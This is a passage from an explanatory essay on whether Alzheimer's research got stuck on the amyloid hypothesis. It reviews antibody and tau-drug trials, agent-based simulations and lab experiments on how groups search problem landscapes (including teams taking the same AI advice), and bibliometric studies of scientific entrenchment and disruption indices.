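Most people with brain swelling had no symptoms, but the donanemab investigators attributed three deaths to the treatment. The FDA approved lecanemab in July 2023 and donanemab a year later. In the donanemab trial, people at the earliest stage of the disease did best, declining 60 percent less than those on placebo, according to Eli Lilly (2023), the drug's maker. This is what one would expect if amyloid acts early, though companies can usually find some subgroup that did better than the rest.

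### Whether patients would notice

Guth cites published thresholds of 1.0 to 1.5 points for the smallest difference that matters to someone with mild dementia, and both drugs fall short of them. But people on placebo in the lecanemab trial declined by only 1.66 points in 18 months, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely could not have beaten placebo by more than that. Lecanemab would have had to slow decline by 60 percent to reach the lower threshold and 90 percent to reach the upper one. Lanctôt and colleagues (2025) made the same point with simulations, and concluded that using these thresholds to judge differences between groups wrongly dismisses months of preserved ability. Guth first cites their simulations as a reason to doubt the drugs and gives their conclusion only later.

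Lecanemab's effect is easier to interpret as time than as points on a rating scale. After 18 months, the average person on the drug had declined about as far as a person on placebo had after 13, a delay of about five months. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether that justifies infusions every two weeks, repeated brain scans and the risk of swelling.

The benefit would matter more if it kept growing. It did grow over three years in an extension of the donanemab trial, but American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit* explains that the extension compared treated patients with untreated people from a separate study, who may have differed in other ways.

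In April 2026 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, describes the effect on thinking and dementia severity at 18 months as "trivial". Brain swelling affected 119 in 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 in 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully, and that future research should pursue other approaches.

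The review drew heavy criticism. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that their makers had withdrawn. One of those drugs, solanezumab, doesn't clear plaques, so its failure shows little about what clearing them does. The critics are right that the pooled average understates the effect of the two drugs on the market. But lecanemab's effect falls below the usual thresholds even on its own, so the dispute over what counts as a meaningful effect would remain without pooling.

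### How the rivals have done

Guth, though a harsh critic of the amyloid programme, reports that rival theories have mostly not done well when companies tested them properly. One might expect better results if the field had been neglecting a better theory. Diabetes patients who took drugs like semaglutide seemed to develop dementia less often, so its maker, Novo Nordisk, ran two trials with 3,808 people. Semaglutide improved some biological markers but did not help patients' thinking. An antibody meant to activate the brain's immune cells reached its target but had no clinical effect. In November 2025 Johnson & Johnson stopped a trial of posdinemab, an antibody against tau.

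The infection theory has a similarly mixed record. In Taiwanese medical records, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) found far less dementia among people with herpes who had taken antiviral drugs. But in a trial reported in 2025, a group at Columbia University gave 120 people with early Alzheimer's and past herpes infections either an antiviral or a placebo, and the antiviral did not help.

The shingles vaccine has produced more encouraging evidence. Wales offered it from 2013 to people born on or after 2 September 1933, and people born just before that date never qualified. Eyting, Geldsetzer and colleagues compared the two groups in *Nature* in 2025 and found that getting the vaccine cut new dementia diagnoses over seven years by about a fifth. People born a few weeks apart should be alike in most other ways, so this is much better evidence than the usual comparison between people who choose a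 vaccine and people who don't. However, the study covered all kinds of dementia, and the vaccine might work by stimulating the immune system generally. Even if a virus does trigger Alzheimer's, the amyloid hypothesis could still be right, because the virus might do its damage by causing amyloid to build up, as Itzhaki's experiments on mice suggested.

The most promising rival is diranersen, a drug that lowers tau. It is a short strand of genetic material that doctors inject into the spinal fluid. It reduces the amount of tau that cells make, whereas the antibodies that failed act mostly on tau outside cells. Diranersen's maker, Biogen (2026), reported a trial with 416 people, none of whom had taken an amyloid drug.

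| Dose | People | Less decline than placebo at 18 months (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every six months | 60 | 0.54 (26%) |
| 115 mg every six months | 115 | 0.28 (14%) |
| 115 mg every three months | 116 | 0.18 (9%) |

The trial's main purpose was to show that higher doses work better, but the opposite happened. The best result came from the smallest group, where luck matters most, and at 18 months none of the doses did better than placebo on a separate measure of daily activities. But tau in the spinal fluid fell by 50 to 65 percent, and the gain at the lowest dose was about as large as lecanemab's.

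Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that by November 2026 the gap for that dose had widened to 1.09 points, or 38 percent, after 96 weeks. By then all participants knew they were on the drug, and those who had started on placebo had received at most one dose. Biogen plans a larger trial to confirm the effect.

The failures of semaglutide and antivirals don't show that the field gave rival theories enough attention, because one failed drug rarely refutes a theory. Supporters of these treatments can argue that patients received them too late, as amyloid researchers have argued for years about their own drugs.

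### Treating people before they have symptoms

In people with mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid-beta levels in the spinal fluid start to change about 25 years before symptoms, and plaques show up on brain scans about 15 years before. If amyloid starts a chain of damage that later continues on its own, a drug that removes amyloid should work much better in people who don't yet have symptoms.

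The evidence on treating people before they have symptoms is thin so far. The A4 trial gave healthy older people with amyloid in their brains either solanezumab or a placebo for four and a half years and found no benefit, but solanezumab doesn't clear plaques. Another antibody, gantenerumab, had failed in a randomized trial in people with inherited mutations that cause Alzheimer's. Researchers kept treating the participants, and 22 who had no symptoms at the start took it for eight years on average. Their risk of dementia was about half that of similar people outside the trial. Guth rightly says that such a small group without a randomized comparison can't confirm anything.

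Larger trials are under way. Eli Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing donanemab for up to 332 weeks in people aged 55 to 80 who have no symptoms. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* gives the planned enrolment as 2,996, including some 800 in an added one-year safety study. The registered completion date is November 2027. *Targeting Amyloid-β Proteins as Potential Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutics* lists AHEAD 3-45, a similar trial of lecanemab, as ending in October 2027.

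### What would show that the field was stuck

Critics had proposed rival theories that others could work on, but nobody has yet shown that any of them is better than the amyloid hypothesis. Researchers pursuing some of these theories struggled to get funding in a community that favoured its own members, an obstacle breast surgeons also faced. Tau is the clearest case of a rival that deserved more work than it got. Alzheimer saw tau tangles in 1906, and they match the severity of symptoms better than plaques do. Yet companies ran only one tau trial for every seven aimed at amyloid. This is partly because tau is mostly inside cells, where antibodies have trouble reaching it.

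If donanemab and lecanemab clear the plaques from healthy people's brains in the prevention trials, but those people decline as fast as people given a placebo, that would suggest the field was stuck. The evidence would be much stronger if a drug that doesn't act on amyloid then produced a larger benefit in a randomized trial, especially if researchers could have developed that drug years earlier. If early treatment instead delays symptoms by years, the hypothesis was good enough to build on, and the earlier trials failed mostly because they treated people too late and with the wrong drugs.

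If diranersen and the prevention trials both succeeded, the dispute about funding would remain open. Tau comes after amyloid in the cascade, so an effective tau drug would be compatible with the hypothesis. But it would also suggest that patients waited longer than necessary because so few people worked on tau.

A negative result from the prevention trials might not end the argument, because many people with amyloid in their brains stay well for years. Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on the trials, calculated that including such people makes it harder to detect a benefit. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could therefore blame a failure on the choice of participants. This would be harder to do if they said before the results arrive how much plaque the drugs must clear and how far the placebo group must decline for the test to count as fair.

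## Simulations and laboratory experiments on group search

Researchers who study how groups solve problems can run small-scale versions of experiments that are impossible on a real field, such as repeating the last forty years of Alzheimer's research with the grants shared out differently. They invent a landscape of possible solutions, have simulated scientists or volunteers search it, and change one condition at a time, usually how much each person sees of the others' work. In many of the simulations, groups that are quick to copy their best results end up with a worse solution than groups that are slower to copy them. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Most of the simulations let scientists learn exactly how good a theory is by trying it once, which nobody could do in the historical cases.

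### The NK landscape

Anyone can make up scores for eight theories by hand, but scoring a million takes a recipe. The usual one is the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced in 1987 to study how genes interact. A solution consists of N yes/no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. A computer draws these values at random, and the height of a solution is their average:

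$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(d_i;\,S_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is choice $i$, $S_i$ stands for the settings of the K choices that affect it, and $\phi_i$ is the resulting value, between 0 and 1.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) illustrates the idea with drug development teams. For a small version with invented numbers, suppose a team must decide whether to screen compounds with machine learning and whether to collect new patient data, and each decision affects the value of the other (N = 2, K = 1).

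| Machine learning | New patient data | Value of the machine-learning choice | Value of the data choice | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

A team that uses neither machine learning nor the patient data is at a local maximum. If K were 0, machine learning would be worth the same with or without the patient data, and the team could decide on each separately.

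The number of peaks grows with K, starting from one when K is 0. When K is as large as possible (N − 1), changing any choice redraws every value, so neighbouring solutions have unrelated heights. A solution is then a peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 choices there are about a million solutions and, on average, about 50,000 peaks. Most studies use a value of K in between. If N is 20 and K is 5, changing one choice alters about six of the 20 values, so neighbouring solutions still have similar heights and there are far fewer peaks.

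### Why fast copying ends lower

In 1991 the management scholar James March used a simulation with no peaks to show that an organisation can learn too quickly. The world consisted of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. For each fact, each of 50 people held a belief or had no opinion, and the organisation had an official view. In each period, people adopted the official view on each fact with a fixed probability, while the official view moved towards the beliefs of those who were right about more facts than it was.

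*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling, 2024) reports that March's simulated organisations did better when people were slow to adopt the official view, though they took longer to agree. If people who disagree with the official view on some point each have a 0.9 probability of adopting it in each period, and the view stays the same, 99 percent of them will have adopted it after two periods. If the probability is 0.1, 81 percent will still disagree, and the organisation has time to learn from them where they are right. Once everybody holds the official view, the organisation can learn nothing more from its members, and any errors they share are permanent. Organisations that mixed fast and slow learners did better than those with only one kind.

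David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied the question in 2007 with 100 simulated people searching an NK landscape, where each solution combined 20 choices and the payoff of each choice depended on five others (K = 5). In each round, everyone looked at the solutions of the people they were connected to and copied the best one if it beat their own. Anyone who saw nothing better changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly at first but ended with worse solutions than when each person could see only the nearest few.

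In a fully connected group, everybody copies the leader in the first round, so all 100 people are now at the same point. Each then tries changing one of the 20 choices at random. If one of those changes would help, the chance that nobody tries it is $0.95^{100}$, or less than 1 percent. The group therefore quickly climbs to a nearby peak and stops there, because no single change helps and nobody will accept a lower score. If the 100 people instead stand in a line and each sees only the two next to them, a good solution needs up to 99 rounds to spread from one end to the other. Meanwhile, different parts of the line climb different peaks, and the best of these eventually spreads to everyone.

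On simple problems with one peak, this advantage disappears, and dense networks do better because they spread the answer faster. Smaldino and colleagues argue that on hard problems almost anything that prolongs transient diversity improves the final solution, though the group takes longer to reach it. Stubbornness and mistakes both prolong diversity. In one NK simulation, groups did better when people failed to copy some parts of a solution and kept their own instead, even when they failed to copy half of it.

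### Two experiments that disagree

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea with people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six searched on computers for a cure for a virus by mixing six ingredients. Successful mixtures became ingredients for later ones. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B, reached by different routes.

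In some groups, all six people could see everything the others found. In the rest, as *Collective minds* describes, people worked in three pairs that swapped members twice. None of the fully connected groups discovered the most complex cures, while ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports a 58 percent success rate for the partly connected ones. If the 24 groups were split evenly, that would be seven of twelve against none of twelve, a gap that would arise by chance in about one in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups failed because they built on whichever discovery came first. The pairs could follow separate routes, and the swaps then brought A and B together.

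Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in 2012. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, they report 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Each player could see what three others had found. Each group was connected in one of eight networks, which differed in how many steps separated the players. Groups did better in networks where news of good finds spread in fewer steps, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour networks where it spread slowly.

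Copying does more harm in the virus game, where a group that follows one line of work never makes the other discovery it needs. In the oil game, a player can move straight to any spot that someone else has found, and reaching the highest peak doesn't require two separate discoveries. "Connected" also means different things in the two experiments. Players in the oil game saw at most three other players' results, whereas everyone in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups saw all five of their groupmates' results. So even the best-connected oil players saw fewer of each other's results than members of the groups that failed to find the cure.

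How people use the information matters too. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in one simulation. They simulated 100 people and 15 choices with K = 7 for 200 rounds, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When people looked at three others and copied the best, sparse networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. When they copied the most common solution among the three, and only if it beat their own, dense networks did better. This second rule outperformed copying the best in every network, because people kept searching by themselves whenever the three disagreed.

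Barkoczi and Galesic think the oil players used something like the majority rule, because they were much more likely to copy a solution if two or three neighbours had it than if only one did. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the players' behaviour. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates people who can either copy each other or combine their different skills to find new solutions. Sparse networks do better when people mostly copy, and dense ones when they mostly work together. Smaldino and colleagues also cite evidence that human players keep track of what their neighbours are doing and avoid repeating it, which simulated copiers can't do.

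Other experiments suggest that which network works best depends mainly on the problem. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers to earn points. Tight local cliques helped when the problem rewarded broad search, while long-range links were better when it did not. In *Facts and figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer gave 16-person networks a problem that required gathering information and proposing theories to explain it. People in networks with many tight clusters gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories.

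This last result is a reason not to give scientists a single rule about communication, since research involves both activities. Some of the historical cases look more like the virus game than the oil game. Kepler, for example, combined Copernicus's layout with Tycho's measurements. He needed access to both, so keeping groups apart forever would not have helped.

### Followers and mavericks

Groups can also differ in how their members search. In 2009 the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published a simulation in which scientists explore a large grid. Each square represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents how significant the truths found there would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Some scientists, called followers, prefer approaches that others have tried and found better than their own, while mavericks avoid approaches that others have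 tried.

Mavericks did much better. Even small groups found the hills and explored much of them, while followers tended to get stuck among approaches others had already covered. Adding a few mavericks to a community of followers improved the results considerably. Readers could take this as an argument for protecting a minority of unconventional scientists.

In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson undercut Weisberg and Muldoon's argument for mixing mavericks with followers. They traced its conclusions partly to errors in how the simulation handled followers, and showed that deliberately seeking novelty is not always the best way to search. Even in the original results, a community made up only of mavericks did best, which is no reason to want a mixture. When they extended the analysis to NK landscapes, they found grounds for doubting that learning from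 others helps much on complicated problems.

Johanna Thoma's 2015 reply was more favourable to a division of labour. Thoma thought that mavericks beat mixed groups only because of unrealistic assumptions, such as that scientists can move only to neighbouring approaches. In Thoma's version, some scientists look for approaches unlike anyone else's, and others look for approaches close to existing work without duplicating it. Mixed communities did better than uniform ones if scientists could change approach fairly easily and knew enough about what others were doing. In an entrenched field, scientists may not be able to change approach that easily.

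Huang describes a related simulation that compares teams of the best individual searchers with teams picked at random. The landscape is a ring of 2,000 positions, and each searcher has three fixed step sizes. A searcher with steps of 1, 6 and 3 checks one position ahead, then six, then three, and moves whenever the new position is higher. The random teams did worse on smooth landscapes. They did better on rugged ones, because the best searchers tended to use similar steps and so missed the same places.

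Evidence from real teams gives this idea only modest support. Smaldino and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that only diversity in members' specialist roles was consistently associated with better performance. In one experiment, teams with a moderate range of thinking styles did better than teams with very similar or very different styles. A field that wants more varied research may therefore need people with different training more than people with unconventional temperaments.

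### The same advice for everyone

Fazelpour and colleagues use the NK landscape to study what happens when many scientists take advice from the same AI system. They simulate 100 research teams, each with 20 choices to make. Ten are computational, such as how to analyse data. The AI tool can't help with the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. In the main version, each team has the expertise to change ten of its 20 choices by itself.

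In each round, a team looks at its neighbours' solutions with probability 0.1 and copies the best one if it is an improvement. In the other rounds, it either uses the AI tool or tries one change of its own. If teams use the tool in half of those rounds, it takes up 45 percent of all rounds and experimenting takes up another 45 percent. The simplest tool finds the most successful team in the community and recommends that team's ten computational choices to everyone. Teams adopt the recommendation only if it raises their score.

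The results depend on how separate the computational and non-computational halves of the problem are. With K = 9, the value of each choice depends on ten choices, including itself. Fazelpour and colleagues measure the share of those ten that lie in the same half as the choice itself. The halves are independent when the share is 1, and at 0.7 about three of the ten lie in the other half. Fazelpour and colleagues compare the uniform tool with two others. One copies the computational choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth. The other recommends whichever single computational change would most help the team that asks.

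| Share in the same half | Uniform advice | Random choice from the top tenth | Advice fitted to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Helps at low to moderate use | Helps, and beats fitted advice slightly when the halves are independent | Helps, but less when the halves are independent |
| 0.7 or less | Little or no benefit, and harmful at heavy use | Little or no benefit, and harmful at heavy use | Helps |

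Uniform advice fails for two reasons. Teams that all adopt the same computational choices stop exploring alternatives, just as the fully connected group did when it copied its leader. The best team's computational choices may also work only with the rest of that team's approach, so other teams reject the advice and waste a round. Across the settings, uniform advice reduced the variety of solutions by about 25 percent on average. It produced quick early gains in every setting, but these often turned into losses when teams had the expertise to change 15 of their 20 choices. Teams that could change only five kept a small benefit because the tool supplied expertise they lacked.

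The fitted tool can suggest something new, while the uniform tool can only pass on what some team already does. To see whether fitting the advice matters apart from this difference, Fazelpour and colleagues tested another tool that also copies from existing teams but picks the team whose computational choices would work best for the one asking. It did much better than the uniform tool, so fitting the advice to the team matters in itself. The fitted tool's advice helped more when teams spent their own time on the choices the tool couldn't handle.

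But the fitted tool has complete information about each team's situation and the exact effect of every change it evaluates, which no real adviser has. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but a team in the simulation spots bad advice at once and loses only a round. Real researchers may not discover for years that a recommended method was wrong, particularly if they asked for help because they lacked the expertise to judge it. The simulation therefore probably understates the harm from bad advice. It also cannot show whether AI tools have already narrowed the range of topics scientists study. Answering that would require publication records.

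### Theories whose height nobody can see

The simulated teams can judge advice easily because anyone who tries a solution sees exactly how good it is. Huang points out that they have no reason to check a colleague's result, since nobody is ever mistaken about it. Geologists in 1930 could not see the merits of Holmes's mechanism for continental drift so directly. The bandit model that philosophers applied to ulcers makes the opposite simplification, with only two options but results that can mislead.

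Huang combines the two kinds of model by adding random error to what searchers see on a landscape. Error often improved the group's results because it made searchers explore. A searcher who overrates a worse neighbouring solution will step down into a valley by mistake, and may come out on the other side. But real scientists usually notice that an intermediate theory is doing badly, so it would be unwise to rely on such mistakes to get a field off a local maximum.

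Error can also move a field away from a good theory. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulate scientists who test a statistical model against the current consensus using 100 new data points at a time. Whichever fits better, after a penalty for complexity, becomes the consensus. Only one of the 14 possible models is true. Some scientists test small changes to the consensus, some add interactions between its factors, some pick any model at random, and some repeat the previous experiment. Communities found the true model faster when they included scientists who picked models at random, but they could also abandon it after a misleading sample. Communities with an equal share of each type did well overall on finding the true model, staying with it and producing repeatable results.

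Scientists also argue about theories, which models based on copying scores leave out. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) represents a theory as a set of hypotheses that each take about 30 days to investigate. Simulated scientists discover objections to these hypotheses, look for replies, and move to a rival theory when they can defend too few of their own theory's hypotheses. In this model, sharing more information mostly helped or did no harm. When each group worked on a single theory, groups whose members hid objections to their own theory tended to do worse. This fits the ulcer case, but Borg and colleagues count a run as successful if no theory has more scientists working on it than the best one, which is an easier standard than agreement on the truth.

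Smaldino and colleagues note that most of these models also assume that everyone agrees on how to rank solutions and wants the group to find the best one. The first assumption does not hold for physicists who disagree about quantum mechanics, and the second may not have held for breast surgeons, because departing from Halsted's operation put their right to operate at risk.

Simulated scientists also have no careers to protect, and they switch to a better solution as soon as they see one. The landscape models therefore can't show how a field stays stuck on a worse theory after somebody has found a better one.

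## What publication records show about entrenchment

Published papers show what scientists worked on, whom they cited and often who paid for the work. Economists and sociologists have searched millions of these records for signs that established scientists and ideas keep others out.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that studies have found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory. They instead examined what happens to ordinary research when a field loses its leading scientist.

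"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 12,935 highly successful American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, and focuses on the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their average age at death was 61. To define their subfields, the study took each paper that one of these 452 had published as senior author in the last five years of life, and used a PubMed algorithm to find articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had published a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores. The algorithm found 72 related articles, which together count as one subfield.

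Azoulay and colleagues then matched each of these papers with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose senior authors were leading scientists of similar age who were still alive. Herskowitz's paper had ten matches, one of them on hepatitis C. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a leader with 31,142 that did not. The two groups had been growing at about the same rate, so the death probably caused any gap that opened afterward.

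After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published about 21 percent less in the subfield than the matched comparison would predict, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years the two changes roughly cancelled out. Output in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then fell, so the 8.6 percent increase means that people who had never worked with the leader cut back less in the subfields that had lost one. Other scientists went on to cite most of the extra papers heavily.

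| Citation rank of the paper among all papers of its year | Change in output by people who had never worked with the leader |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their papers addressed its central questions but drew on recent ideas from elsewhere and seldom on the subfield's own literature.

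### How leaders might keep others out

Few of the leading scientists were in a position to block their rivals' grants or papers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they expected to lose a contest with someone so prominent. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by 13 percent after the death of a scientist in the more highly cited half of the group, and by only 4 percent after the death of one in the other half.

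The leader's collaborators may also have mattered. Among the more eminent half of leaders, outsiders' output rose by 14 percent where few of the leader's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where more had. Azoulay and colleagues treat such comparisons as suggestive, because some of the differences could be due to chance and the subfields may differ in other ways. If they are right about deterrence, some outsiders never tried to enter and so left no rejected papers or applications to count, whereas in Akerlof and Michaillat's model evaluators turn away candidates who apply.

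A commenter on the online essay *Science advances one funeral at a time* offers a simpler explanation, that famous scientists often keep their funding after their area has stopped producing new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the subfields that gained most were those where the leader's work had already been losing momentum, which fits this explanation.

Under either explanation, newcomers entered later than they otherwise would have, but it is unclear how much harm the delay did. They did not publish more in total after entering, because they moved effort from other subjects, and nobody knows what they would have found there. Azoulay and colleagues add that keeping outsiders away may help a young field build on shared methods, and that the prospect of dominating a field may encourage people to take risks early on. They also warn against applying the results outside the life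 sciences, particularly to subjects that depend on expensive shared equipment.

### Attention in large fields

Established papers might crowd out new ones even if nobody is trying to keep new ideas out. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear each year, overloaded readers and reviewers interpret new work by relating it to well-known papers, and authors learn to present it that way. They also argue that new ideas compete with so many others that none has time to spread gradually from reader to reader.

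Electrical engineering, the largest subject in their data, shows the pattern as it grew.

| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Some of this difference is probably statistical, because the top papers in large fields get more citations and chance changes a large count by a smaller percentage. A paper that gets 20 citations a year will gain or lose four or five by chance from one year to the next, which is more than a fifth of its total, while a paper that gets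 2,000 will gain or lose about 45, or 2 percent. The ranking would therefore be steadier in a large field even if its members read and cited exactly as people in a small one do.

Fields also tend to get older as they grow, and a mature field might settle on a set of classic papers whatever its size. Chu and Evans test this in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. Within a subject, and allowing for the passage of time, ten times as many papers a year raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, well short of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields. Size seems to matter, but less than the simple comparison suggests.

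The supplement also shows that experienced authors change what they cite as their field grows. When a field is ten times larger, the same author's citations are about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 percent of papers. This counts against the idea that only younger scientists, trained in a crowded field, rely on the classics.

### The dispute over disruption

Chu and Evans also report that papers in large fields are less "disruptive". They use an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents. Of the later papers that cite an article or the works it builds on, let $N_i$ be the number that cite the article but none of the works in its reference list, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the earlier works. The index is

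$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

If 30 later papers cite the article but not its sources, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the sources, $D$ is 0.2. A positive score is supposed to mean that the article has replaced what came before. Chu and Evans estimate that 49 percent of new papers score above zero in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 27 percent in a field with 10,000 and 13 percent in a field with 100,000.

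But the score depends on how many works an article cites. Suppose each later paper that cites the article has a 2 percent chance of also citing any given work on the article's reference list. If the list has ten works, about 18 percent of the later papers will cite at least one of them, and the score will be positive. If it has fifty, about 64 percent will, and the score will be negative, though the article is no less original. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, this effect accounts for part of the fall that Chu and Evans found.

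Missing data can also distort the index. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that an article with no recorded references gets the highest possible score by definition, and that databases may contain many such articles because of faulty records. If these gaps are more common in older records, science will appear to become less disruptive over time, as Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024).

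Huang and Xie proposed a replacement called 1D, which scores an article against each of its references separately and takes the average. Lin, Yang and Wu replied that 1D rises with the length of the reference list, and that many obscure references can outweigh the few that matter. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested both measures and six others on 10.7 million papers. They checked whether papers associated with honours such as Nobel Prizes, or chosen by *Science* as breakthroughs of the year, scored higher than other papers. An honoured paper outscored a randomly chosen one 47 percent of the time on the original index, which is slightly worse than chance, 88 percent of the time on 1D, and 95 percent of the time on a simple citation count. Adding 1D to the citation count barely improved the results, and 1D also gave review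 articles higher disruption scores on average than original research.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are an imperfect test, because a paper can win one for completing an old programme of work. But an index that identifies prizewinning papers no better than chance is a weak basis for policy.

Cui and colleagues used the disruption index in a 2026 *Science* article to study whether ageing scientists slow the renewal of ideas. Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age* reports the result, which covers more than 12.5 million scientists. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reanalysed the data and found that the index ranked Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for over 55 percent of their papers. The figure for China, where scientists have about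 the same average career age, was 27 percent. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small research systems may cite local work instead of the international literature, which raises the score without any breakthrough.

Cui and colleagues also argued that American science relied more on older literature after the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras note that references in American papers became only about 0.3 years older relative to those in British papers, and the difference was statistically significant in just two of the years studied. They add that the average age of references has been rising for decades in both countries.

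These problems weaken one of Azoulay and colleagues' side results, that the newcomers' papers were not especially disruptive, because it relies on the index. Chu and Evans's figures on citation shares and rankings don't use the index, so they are unaffected.

### The price of an unusual choice

Scientists may also stay close to established work because leaving it rarely benefits them. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) maps biomedical chemistry using 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals once they have appeared in the same paper. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent repeated a known pair, 12.4 percent joined two known chemicals for the first time and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links rose from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

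Papers with new links earned more citations, but Foster and colleagues think the reward was too small to make up for the risk of not publishing. A paper that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, one with a new link 11.00 and one with a new chemical 12.90. For a scientist trying to maximize citations, trying a new link is worthwhile only if the chance of publishing is at least 76 percent (8.38/11.00) of the chance with a safe project. For a new chemical the figure is 65 percent. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects do this well. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did, which suggests that some people gamble in the hope of exceptional success. Foster says that scientists who innovate "are playing for posterity" in a university press release about the version published in 2015, *Pressure to 'publish or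 perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015).

Foster and colleagues could not observe the failure rate because failed projects leave no papers, so their conclusion that the risk isn't worth taking rests on their judgement. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) gives it some support. Across fields and career stages, scientists who moved further from their earlier work published less successfully, and their work had less impact. The penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people into new subjects.

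This seems to conflict with Azoulay and colleagues' finding that newcomers wrote unusually well-cited papers. But those newcomers chose which field to join and when, so they may have had the most to offer. Most scientists who change subject probably have no such advantage.

New links are also a poor measure of new theories. A paper on a new antibody against amyloid could count as innovative on Foster and colleagues' map, even though such a drug is a small step within the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease. A paper that used familiar chemicals to argue for a different cause might count as traditional.

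### Artificial intelligence and the range of topics

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated what happens when many research teams take the same AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a similar narrowing in real papers. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, for those that applied AI methods. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent.

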